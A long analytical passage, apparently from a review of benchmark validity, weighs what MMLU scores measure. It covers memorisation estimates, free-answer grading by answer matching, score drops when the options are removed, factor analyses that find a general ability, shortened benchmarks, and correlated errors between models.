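The most direct solution is to use questions that models can't have seen. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a replacement for MMLU, draws questions from a wider range of sources and applies three rules to reduce the chance that models have already seen them. Its validation set is public, but its test set is secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU.

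That 14.6-point difference is too large for memory alone to explain. GPT-4o would have had to remember the answers to about 55% of the MMLU questions it couldn't otherwise answer, and its low score on the flawed Virology items is evidence against memory on that scale. A good part of the difference is probably due to difficulty, since the developers describe the new test as challenging and its questions come from different sources.

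### How many points memory adds

We can make a rough estimate for a current model. Let $s$ be its score, $e$ the share of the test it has seen, and $m$ the share of answers it remembers among the seen items that it would otherwise miss. If seen items are about as hard as the others, then

$$\text{points from memory} = \frac{e\,m\,(1-s)}{1-e\,m}$$

The table gives the result for a score of 94%. The first two rows use the shares of questions found online by Reddy M and Karmakar and by BenchMarker. The third allows for the copies that BenchMarker missed.

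| Share of test seen | Remembers 10% | Remembers 25% | Remembers 50% | Remembers all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 45% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 14.0 |

After training on every question in translation, Mistral-7B recovered 27% of the points it had previously missed, and the other three models recovered less. Larger models probably remember more, so 25% to 50% seems a reasonable guess for them. Perfect memory of 70% of the test is very unlikely, since strong models often give a different answer when the answer key is wrong.

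Memorization therefore probably adds zero to five points to a leading model's score, and the best guess is one or two. Even if it adds five, a model that scores 94% would get about 89% on unseen questions of the same kind. The range was wider for older models because they would have answered fewer questions correctly without memorization, so it could add more points.

Three comparisons would reduce the uncertainty about how much prior exposure to the questions raises MMLU scores. Developers could train two copies of a model, with and without the test items, and compare their scores. *LeakScale* (2026) aims to estimate this kind of causal effect. Researchers could also test people who had never seen the questions on a few hundred items that BenchMarker found online and a few hundred that it didn't. If these people also scored 10 points higher on the online items, the gap in BenchMarker's results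 would be due to difficulty. *MMLU-CF* allows a simple check on every new model, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones has probably seen the public ones.

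## Whether the knowledge shows when the options are removed or the questions are new

The sixth premise is that a model's knowledge shows outside the multiple-choice format. If so, a model that picks the right option could also answer without seeing the options, including on previously unpublished questions. Scores fall when researchers remove the options, sometimes by 30 points. But some of that drop occurs because models can no longer guess the right option by chance, and some comes from questions that make no sense without their options.

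### Recognising an answer and producing one

Chandak and colleagues, who trained the options-only classifier, describe the difference formally. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$, in every possible wording. When a model answers freely, it produces a response $R$, and the examiner has to decide whether

$$R \in A_Q$$

In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the question, one correct answer $a$, and some distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, none of which belongs to $A_Q$. It gets the point if it picks $a$ over the distractors, and it may manage this without being able to produce any member of $A_Q$.

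For the calcium item, $A_Q$ includes "a branch of the thyrocervical trunk" and "the inferior thyroid artery", which is the name of that branch. A model has to produce one of these when it answers freely, but when it sees the options it only has to rank the thyrocervical trunk as more plausible than the other three vessels.

When a question has only one correct answer, as most MMLU items do, a test-taker who can produce the answer can also recognise it, but being able to recognise it often isn't enough to produce it. When a question has many correct answers, producing one may be no harder than recognising one. Anyone can name an odd number, for example.

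People also recognise more than they can recall. A student who can't think of the thyrocervical trunk but reliably picks it out from similar vessels knows some anatomy. So a lower score without options doesn't show that a model was matching shallow patterns. To judge whether a drop is unusually large, we would need to know how far people's scores fall on the same questions, and none of the studies below tested people both with and without options.

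### Grading free answers

There was no agreed way to grade free-text answers in 2020, but Chandak and colleagues argue that *answer matching* now works well enough to replace multiple choice. The model being tested is given only the question and writes a response. A second model then compares the response with the dataset's reference answer, given the question, and checks whether they mean the same thing. Usually this only requires recognizing a paraphrase or converting a unit, so the second model can be much weaker than the first.

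They first tried it on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a rule-based program can check. The problems also come in a multiple-choice version. They gave the problems to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and compared the grades from each grading method with the program's.

Two graders will often agree by chance, especially if both pass most answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's $\pi$, which removes the agreement expected from chance. If $P_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $m$ is the average of the two graders' pass rates, then

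$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Options hidden, most probable option text counts as the answer | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the response without a reference answer | 0.72 |
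| Qwen3-1.7B matches the response to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the response to the reference | 0.98 |

A tiny model given the reference answer graded responses far better than a very large one without it. Ordinary multiple choice did badly, and 85% of its errors gave the tested model credit for a problem it had got wrong in free form. That model's free-form accuracy was about 52%. These figures imply that multiple choice scored it at roughly 76% and gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the problems.

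Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If the model had solved 52% of the problems and guessed the rest among four options, it would have scored 64%, and $\pi$ would have been about 0.75. In mathematics, a model can also put each option into an equation and see which one works, which is easier than solving it. That method wouldn't help with a factual question, such as one about the blood supply of the parathyroid glands, so the gap is probably larger for mathematics than for factual questions.

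The comparison is also slightly unfair to multiple choice. The matching models and the program graded the same responses, but the multiple-choice test was a separate attempt. A model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time, so even a second free-form attempt wouldn't have agreed perfectly with the first.

The true-or-false method shows that two tests can produce similar scores while crediting different answers. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, almost the same as the free-form figure, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved.

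### The same comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA

Chandak and colleagues needed people to check the answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, because no program can check an answer about history or genetics. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to rate each of MMLU-Pro's about 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on how well it worked without its options, and kept the roughly 5,500 that scored at least 8. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions.

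Two researchers then independently compared every response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. A numerical answer had to be within 1% of the reference. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. Both approved 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions, and the results below come from those.

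On both tests, recent models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that graded without a reference agreed less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least. This is good evidence that answer matching measures what people would count as a correct free answer. Multiple choice may still measure knowledge, since a student's multiple-choice results would also disagree with her free answers on some questions.

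Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best models tested reached about 60%. Rankings of 17 models also changed. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's output dropped considerably in rank. Smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had optimised these smaller models for chat, where people expect free-form answers.

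The choice of questions also affected the rankings. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell sharply on the full MMLU-Pro but not on the filtered questions. Changing the model that did the matching made no significant difference.

The filtering left out most of MMLU-Pro. If 46% of the questions pass the first filter and 62% of those pass the second, only about 28% remain. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions, and subjects with numerical answers lost the fewest. So the experiment provides comparatively little evidence about the humanities, which make up a third of MMLU.

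Answer matching can't easily handle questions with several different correct answers unless someone lists them all. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

Models wrote longer responses when they saw the options. They typically tried to solve the question freely first, then went back over it or checked the options one by one if their answer wasn't on the list. A model that works this way is using its knowledge, but it also gets a warning when its first answer isn't listed, which users of a chatbot can't give it.

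### MMLU without its options

Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, made a free-form version of MMLU. They asked GPT-4 whether each question made sense without its options. One question that did was "Let x = 1. What is x << 3 in Python 3?" (the answer is 8), and one that didn't was "Which of the following statements is true?"

They checked 100 of the rejected questions by hand and found that about 40 were suitable. They therefore had GPT-4 score every rejected question from 1 to 10 and restored the higher-scoring ones. This left 7,784 of the 14,042 questions, or 55%. GPT-4 also graded the answers against the original keys, and its grades agreed well with a person's on a sample of 100.

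The first two columns of figures show accuracy on these questions with and without the options. The third uses the standard correction for guessing to predict the score each model would get if removing the options took away only its lucky guesses.

| Model | With options | Without options | Predicted without options | Unexplained drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 7.8 |
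| Mistral Large | 79.5 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 61.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.7 | 56.0 | 54.3 | −1.8 |

The five models lost 10.4 points on average. Myrzakhan and colleagues emphasise a drop of about 25 points, but that is an average over nine tests. One is HellaSwag, where GPT-4 fell from 91% to 24% because a short story has many sensible continuations and the dataset accepts only one.

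For the two weakest models, the loss of lucky guesses more than accounts for the drop. GPT-3.5 did better without options than the correction for guessing predicts, possibly because its strong preference for certain letters had lowered its multiple-choice score, or because the grader was lenient.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each lost about 8 points more than luck can explain. Some of that must be partial knowledge, where a model could recognise an answer it couldn't produce. But some of the 7,784 questions probably still needed their options. Myrzakhan and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 included "Which of the following best describes the structure that collects urine in the body?" as an example of a borderline question, and a question like that can have several good answers. Such questions lower a strong model's score more, because a weak model would have missed many of them anyway.

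The ranking of the five models did not change. In 2024, then, models with high MMLU scores could also answer most of the answerable questions without the options, though their scores overstated that ability by roughly ten points.

### A larger drop in medicine

*From Small to Large* reports results for 2026 models on medical exams rather than MMLU. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions with and without the options, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without the options, still fell from about 90% to about 66%.

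The most direct reading of the paper is that much of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options rather than medical knowledge. If so, this would be a serious problem for the sixth premise. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the result, since an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts by the grader, but there are other possible explanations.

Correcting for guessing lowers 82.3% to 76.4%, which leaves about 25 points to explain. The paper doesn't describe removing questions that need their options, and some clearly do, such as one that begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". If a third of the questions were like this, and the models knew the answers to 76.4% of both kinds of question, they would score 50.9% without the options, which is the observed figure. A third is plausible, because the second-largest source of questions, after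 the US licensing exam, is an Indian exam set called MedMCQA, and Myrzakhan and colleagues' filter rejected 45% of that set.

The models also wrote much less without the options. MedGemma 27B, a Google model specialised in medicine, used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, counting the question itself. It can't have done much step-by-step reasoning in 180 tokens. It and the smaller MedGemma model had the two largest drops, 37.6 and 40.0 points. The paper suggests that medical training makes a model depend more on the options, but less reasoning could also explain the drops.

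Multiple choice also made the smaller models look closer to the larger ones. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Lucky guesses can explain all of that difference, because the correction for guessing widens every gap by a third, which would turn 10.1 into 13.5.

The 31-point drop is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much these models depended on the options. Repeating the experiment would give a much better estimate if it used the same amount of reasoning and only questions that a doctor considers answerable and that also pass an answerability filter.

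### Questions about yesterday's news

A model that remembers the text of an answer can still give it when the options are removed, so exposing it takes new questions. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from BBC News articles over 14 days in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were close to correct, such as a slightly wrong number or a quotation from the wrong person. Six chatbots answered in six languages, with web search on.

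The four best chatbots scored between 90% and 96%. To see how much the options helped, Suzgun and colleagues ran another day's questions with and without them, using three models to grade the free-form answers. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without options, and the ranking of the chatbots didn't change. Correcting for guesses among five options would lower the 86.9% only to 83.6%, so guessing doesn't explain about 13 points of the fall. The best systems lost less, a total of 11 to 13 points.

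These scores measure search ability as much as knowledge. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer, and more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none. A person with the same articles would also do better choosing from a list than writing an answer, particularly if the question was vague about how exact the answer should be.

The result without web search is more useful for interpreting MMLU. The models were trained before the events took place, so they couldn't have learned most of the answers. They still got 51% to 61% right, far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

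Some questions were about older facts that a model might know, such as when a district of Ankara split off from its neighbour. But many of the correct answers must have come from judging which option was most plausible, given what else the model knew about the people and places involved. The standard correction for guessing counts these as answers the model knew.

Suppose a leading model guesses equally well on MMLU questions it doesn't know, getting 56% of them right. Using the formula for shortcuts, a score of 94% would mean that it knows

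$$k = \frac{0.94 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 86\%$$

of the answers. This is close to the low end of the estimates from options-only tests, and it may be a fairer one, because a model taking MMLU sees the question too. The estimate is only rough. MMLU has four options instead of five, and its exam questions may be easier or harder to guess than news questions.

Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some questions so that they rested on a false premise. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on questions without a false premise scored between 19% and 70% on these. The model that accepted the false detail most often did so 64% of the time. MMLU almost never requires a test-taker to reject a question, so even a perfect score can't show whether a model would detect a mistake in what a user tells it.

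### MMLU-Pro

Before answer matching became practical, test designers usually reduced guessing by adding more options. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024 as a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question and more questions that require reasoning.

The ten models in the BenchMarker audit averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, the averages are 72% and 59%, so fewer lucky guesses explain only about 3 points of the 16-point gap. The rest reflects harder questions, stronger distractors, or new mistakes.

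There is some evidence that MMLU-Pro's extra options, many of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, introduced new mistakes. Balepur and colleagues compared the two tests using their software for finding badly written questions. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share in which a distractor was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero", but another option is "does not change".

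Implausible distractors raise scores because they are easy to reject, so a question with ten options may have only six or seven plausible ones. A second correct option lowers scores because a knowledgeable model loses the point about half the time.

The software seems to mark too many distractors as correct. Human reviewers for MMLU-Redux found more than one correct option in only about 1.5% of MMLU questions, compared with the software's 10%. And if 22% of MMLU-Pro questions had a second correct option, a model that identified every correct option and chose between the two at random would score 89%. The increase from 10% to 22% is more believable than either number, because the software applied the same standard to both tests.

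Today's best models score slightly above that 89%. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on a benchmark-tracking website, lists the top MMLU-Pro scores at about 91%, and Eltahir and colleagues measured 89.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The harder questions therefore separated models for only about two years. Guessing helps little with ten options, so scores this high are better evidence of knowledge than the same scores on MMLU would be. But MMLU-Pro is also public, and a trained classifier can infer more about the correct answer from its machine-written options than from MMLU's.

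Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company tests models, now lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations. None of the nine tests in the company's main index is multiple choice.

### Tests that count wrong answers against a model

Multiple-choice tests like MMLU reward guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions without guessing. On the rest, one picks an option at random and the other responds "I don't know." With four options, the first would score about 70% and the second 60%, although most people would rather get medical information from the second.

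One free-answer test, SimpleQA, is a 2024 set of short factual questions. Chandak and colleagues note that its creators told question writers to choose questions with a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. Because these questions never depended on options, SimpleQA avoids the main difficulty with turning MMLU into a free-answer test.

Artificial Analysis runs a similar test called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 private questions with open answers. It reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. The two models in the example would have very different hallucination rates but about the same accuracy, since blind guesses at open answers are rarely correct. In the company's overall index, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

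A model could do very well on MMLU and still have low accuracy or a high hallucination rate on a free-answer test. If that test has more obscure questions, low accuracy shows that the model lacks some knowledge beyond standard exam material. A high hallucination rate shows that the model is poor at recognising what it doesn't know. Neither result would mean that its correct MMLU answers came from shortcuts, but either would matter to a user, who can't see which answers are guesses.

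### Humanity's First Exam

A model may also show knowledge in one answer and not in the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

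The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to answer every variation correctly on every attempt, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. One of the weaker models managed only 18.6%, even though the weaker models could nearly always get a family of variations right at least some of the time.

The drop for the best models is smaller than it looks. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all four questions in a family right on a single pass only $0.97^4$, or 88.5%, of the time. Repeated attempts would lower that further. An average of 85.8% therefore suggests that the errors cluster in certain families and the models are very reliable on the others.

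Models are also unusually likely to get these questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. They also required that a wrong answer would look absurd to a person. Models would score higher on a random selection of easy questions.

The exam is weak evidence of whether a model knows law or anatomy, because none of its questions needs expert knowledge and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which MMLU doesn't test. A model can misread a picture of some mugs and still know which artery supplies the parathyroid glands.

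However, its scoring method would be useful for MMLU. A model that knows an answer, in the practical sense, should still give it when the wording changes, and one attempt at one version can't show that. If a model that scores 94% on single attempts always misses the same questions, it could be right every time on the other 94%. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all four versions of a question right only 78% of the time. Leading models are probably much closer to the first case, because so many of the items they miss have faulty keys or unclear wording. Testing them on four human-checked versions of a few hundred sound MMLU questions would be enough to find out.

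## Whether the score measures many kinds of knowledge or one general ability

The seventh premise is that the total score reflects breadth across many fields rather than some other single trait. A model that does well in one of the 57 subjects usually does well in the rest, so a single number describes most of the differences between models. Models are rarely good at law and poor at chemistry, or the reverse, though we might expect some to be if the subjects measured separate kinds of knowledge.

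Models could gain many separate kinds of knowledge together, so a correlation between their scores in different subjects doesn't have to mean that MMLU measures one general ability. Similarly, a large library has more law books and more chemistry books than a small one, so the number of law books predicts the number of chemistry books quite well, even though they cover different subjects.

### Factor analysis and item response theory

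Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains it by analogy with psychology, where the rows would be people. The method looks for a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, that would explain why the columns rise and fall together. With a single factor, the score of model $i$ on test $j$, measured from the average for that test, is

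$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test score depends on that level (the test's *loading*), and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If scores are in standard units, a loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation between models on that test. A factor with large loadings on every test is a *general factor*. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. Some of the studies below use principal component analysis, a similar method that doesn't separate out $e_{ij}$ as error.

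Item response theory works with single questions instead of whole tests. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If $b = 1$ and $a = 1.5$, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would answer correctly 18%, 50% and 82% of the time. With $a = 0.3$, the figures would be 43%, 50% and 57%, so the question would do little to distinguish the models. In this formula, the chance of a correct answer falls toward zero for very weak models, although guessing would keep it near 25%. A three-parameter version adds this minimum.

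### An audit of 1,000 models

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Dana Paquin and Riddhiman Jain fit the two-parameter formula to 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 test items. The models come from a Hugging Face leaderboard and range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Many are near copies of each other, and Paquin and Jain count 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size.

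Paquin and Jain then ask whether one ability per model is enough. Their alternative gives each model two abilities, one for STEM questions and one for everything else. The split follows Hendrycks and colleagues' list of STEM subjects, so Paquin and Jain couldn't choose one that suited their argument. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. A simpler check, which compared scores on equal numbers of STEM and non-STEM questions and corrected for random error, gave a correlation of 0.977.

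Paquin and Jain stress that these figures are below 1 and conclude that the two parts of MMLU don't measure a single interchangeable ability. They are right, but the difference is small. At a correlation of 0.965, the two abilities share about 93% of their variation (0.965 squared). When Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the answers and tried to predict them, assuming two abilities gave reliably better predictions than assuming one. But averaged over about 700,000 hidden answers, the improvement multiplied the probability assigned to the actual result by only about 1.0003.

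Their boldest claim is that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, not reasoning. To support it, they scored each question on nine features of its text, such as how rare its words are and how many logical steps it seems to involve, and checked which features made questions harder. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. Only one had a clearly different effect in STEM and non-STEM questions after they accounted for similarities between questions in the same subject. STEM questions that mentioned more named entities, such as people and places, tended to be harder, while outside STEM this made no difference.

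This is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning. It uses STEM subjects to represent reasoning and the other subjects to represent recall, but Paquin and Jain acknowledge that College Biology requires a lot of recall and Formal Logic requires inference. The total score also leans towards non-STEM subjects simply because they supply 78% of the questions. Someone choosing models by total score would miss 22% of the top STEM models, but the typical figure was 22.4% when Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM subjects with 19 chosen at random, so the mismatch isn't specific to STEM.

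They also found only a small tendency for better models to lose more accuracy as questions needed more steps, once their formula accounted for the score a model can get by guessing. The initial correlation was −0.77, but simulated models with no such tendency gave −0.90, because weak models already score near the guessing level and their accuracy can't drop much further.

A comparison of seven pairs of duplicate models with almost identical totals shows how far rankings move by chance. Models in the same pair were as many as 11 places apart overall and 23 apart on STEM, so small differences in rank mean very little when so many models have similar scores. A second check removed the items that MMLU-Redux had flagged, to see whether faulty items explained why different things made questions hard in STEM than in other subjects. The flagged items were much harder than the rest, as we would expect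 of items with wrong answer keys, but the difference between subjects remained after their removal. This second check applied to the text features, not to the correlation of 0.965.

The correlation between subjects depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose half of the models guess at everything and average 25% in both law and chemistry, while the other half average 70% in both. Within each half, scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and law and chemistry scores are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the two subjects would still correlate at 0.95, because the strong half is better at both. A sample whose smallest model has 3.2 million parameters must show a good deal of this effect. Among models that all score above 90%, the correlation could be far lower.

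Some evidence points to varied knowledge beneath the single general ability. Paquin and Jain compared other model families with Llama at equal levels of overall ability, and found that between 30% and 45% of the items were noticeably easier or harder for the Yi, Mixtral or Solar family. Families made up of near copies exaggerate these differences, because models built from the same base model share its unusual gaps. Still, the result suggests that two models with the same total score often know different things.

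### One factor behind many tests

Earlier studies had found a strong general factor with other methods. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 open models on 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors, based on a theory of human intelligence, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge.

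Scores on MMLU's knowledge subjects were almost interchangeable. Scores on a mix of law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on a mix of health subjects. If you knew a model's score on the first mix, you could predict its health score with a typical error of about 4 points, compared with 20 if you knew nothing about the model. Some of this agreement may come from how the tests were prepared, because items that didn't rise and fall with the rest were dropped from some of them.

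Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, and the other two mostly concerned mathematics and programming.

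In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer reports the highest figure, 90%, for 19 models on MMLU and four tests of mathematics, coding and science. This is partly because later models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% after he removed the trend over time. He also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. With so few later models, this is weak evidence at best.

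Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders on different tests have an average correlation of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. Most of the negative correlation probably comes from the subtraction itself. After subtracting what five scores have in common, the remainders add up to roughly zero, so their average correlation has to be around −0.25 whatever the models are like.

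The general factor is weaker when models have to write. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, found that 67% of the variation in scores on language-understanding tests, including MMLU, came from some models being better overall. On text-generation tasks, overall differences between models mattered less than particular models being good at particular tasks, which accounted for 46% of the variation. A high MMLU score is therefore a better guide to a model's results on other exams than to how well it summarises a report.

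### What the general factor could be

Model size may partly explain why some models score higher on the general factor than others. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's parameter count and its level on that factor, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, Ryan Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. He used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, so his results bear on MMLU only indirectly. Ordinary factor analysis gave him one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. When he let parameter count influence the factors and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory, the dominant factor disappeared and three others took its place, with 41%,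 36% and 14%.

His own results suggest otherwise. A version with the S-shaped curve but no parameter count also gave three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve split the dominant factor, and the parameter count made hardly any difference. His method also allows factors to correlate with each other, so a general ability could still show up in those correlations. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size evidently still differ in a fairly general way, perhaps because some trained on more or better text.

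Skill at multiple choice is another possible cause, but probably not the main one, because MMLU also correlates with tests that have no answer options. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, correlated at 0.62 to 0.80 with the nine MMLU tests that Ilić and Gignac used. In Krakauer's analysis, a coding test had almost the same loading on the general factor as MMLU.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at format more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a study of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. This gives the multiple-choice explanation less support than it appears to, because the format that stood apart was free answers graded by another model. Multiple-choice tests didn't separate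 cleanly from free answers that a program checks against a fixed answer. The model-graded group also included tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which we would expect to differ from tests of reasoning anyway.

Shared contamination could also produce a general factor. A developer who collects more of the web for training picks up more copies of every public test, so scores on all of them could rise together. This explanation is harder to dismiss because most of the tests in these studies are public.

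The same correlations count against the cruder suspicion that models have simply memorised MMLU. The lookup table from the second section would get 100% on MMLU and fail every other test. But even after Krakauer removed the trend over time, real models' MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 with their scores on each of his other four tests. A model that did better on MMLU than others of its date usually did better at mathematics and coding too, and memorising MMLU's answers doesn't help a model write a program. The correlations can't rule out that memorisation adds a few points to MMLU scores, though, especially if it adds about the same number for every model.

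Training on text from many fields seems the most likely explanation for most of the general factor. Books and web pages cover every field, so a model that trains on more text, or learns more from it, improves in all of them at once. If this is right, the total score does reflect broad knowledge.

A few experiments could separate these explanations:

- Developers could train two copies of a model, one of them without legal texts. If the law score fell and the others barely moved, the total would look like a sum of separate bodies of knowledge.
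- They could leave out practice exam questions instead. If multiple-choice skill were the cause, scores would fall in every subject when the model chose from options, but not when it answered freely.
- Researchers could repeat the factor analysis on unpublished questions. A factor that came from shared copies of the tests should be much weaker there.
- They could also compare models of one size that trained on different amounts of text, which would show how much of the factor is left once size is fixed.

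### Predicting the score from a few dozen questions

If one ability explains most of a model's answers, testing the model on all 14,042 MMLU questions is wasteful. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how researchers usually shorten benchmarks. They use other models' existing answers to choose a small set of questions that track the total score without duplicating each other. Then they fit a formula that predicts a new model's total score from its answers to that set. The main experiments use 5% of each benchmark's questions, which for MMLU would be about 700.

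Item response theory can give a rough estimate of a model's score on a whole test from its answers to a few dozen questions. Suppose half of the test's questions have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1, all with a discrimination of 1.5. If the model's answers to a few dozen of them suggest that its ability is about 1, the formula gives it a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one, so its predicted score is about 73%. tinyBenchmarks uses this idea to predict how a model would do on the questions it wasn't given.

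A random sample of 50 MMLU questions predicts a model's total score with a standard error of about 5.7 points if the model scores 80%. This would be true even if the 57 subjects were unrelated, because the sample draws from across them, so it doesn't show that MMLU measures only one thing. Better evidence for a general ability is that scores in one field predict scores in another, as the law and health scores did.

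Scores on whole benchmarks also predict each other fairly well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a model's scores on five benchmarks predict its scores on others with a median error of 3.9 points. This gives us a simple check for memorisation. If a model's MMLU score were 15 points higher than its other results predict, we should suspect that it had trained on the test, but the check would miss a gain of two points.

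A few dozen chosen questions can predict a model's MMLU score because developers have trained most models in roughly similar ways. A model trained on only those questions would get an excellent predicted score while knowing almost nothing else. So the other 14,000 questions may still test something new, even though current models' scores on them are predictable.

### Making the same mistakes

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the MMLU answers of 71 models. When two models both missed an item, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, and 97.5% of model pairs agreed more often than that.

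Pairs of models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models shared the most mistakes. On a second leaderboard with different questions, models with the same architecture or a similar size also agreed more often.

Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the items that both missed. The data page, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, lists the same accuracy for both, 77.99%. Kim and colleagues know of no announced connection between the two models. It seems more likely that one model appears under two names, or that the data were mixed up, than that the match is a coincidence.

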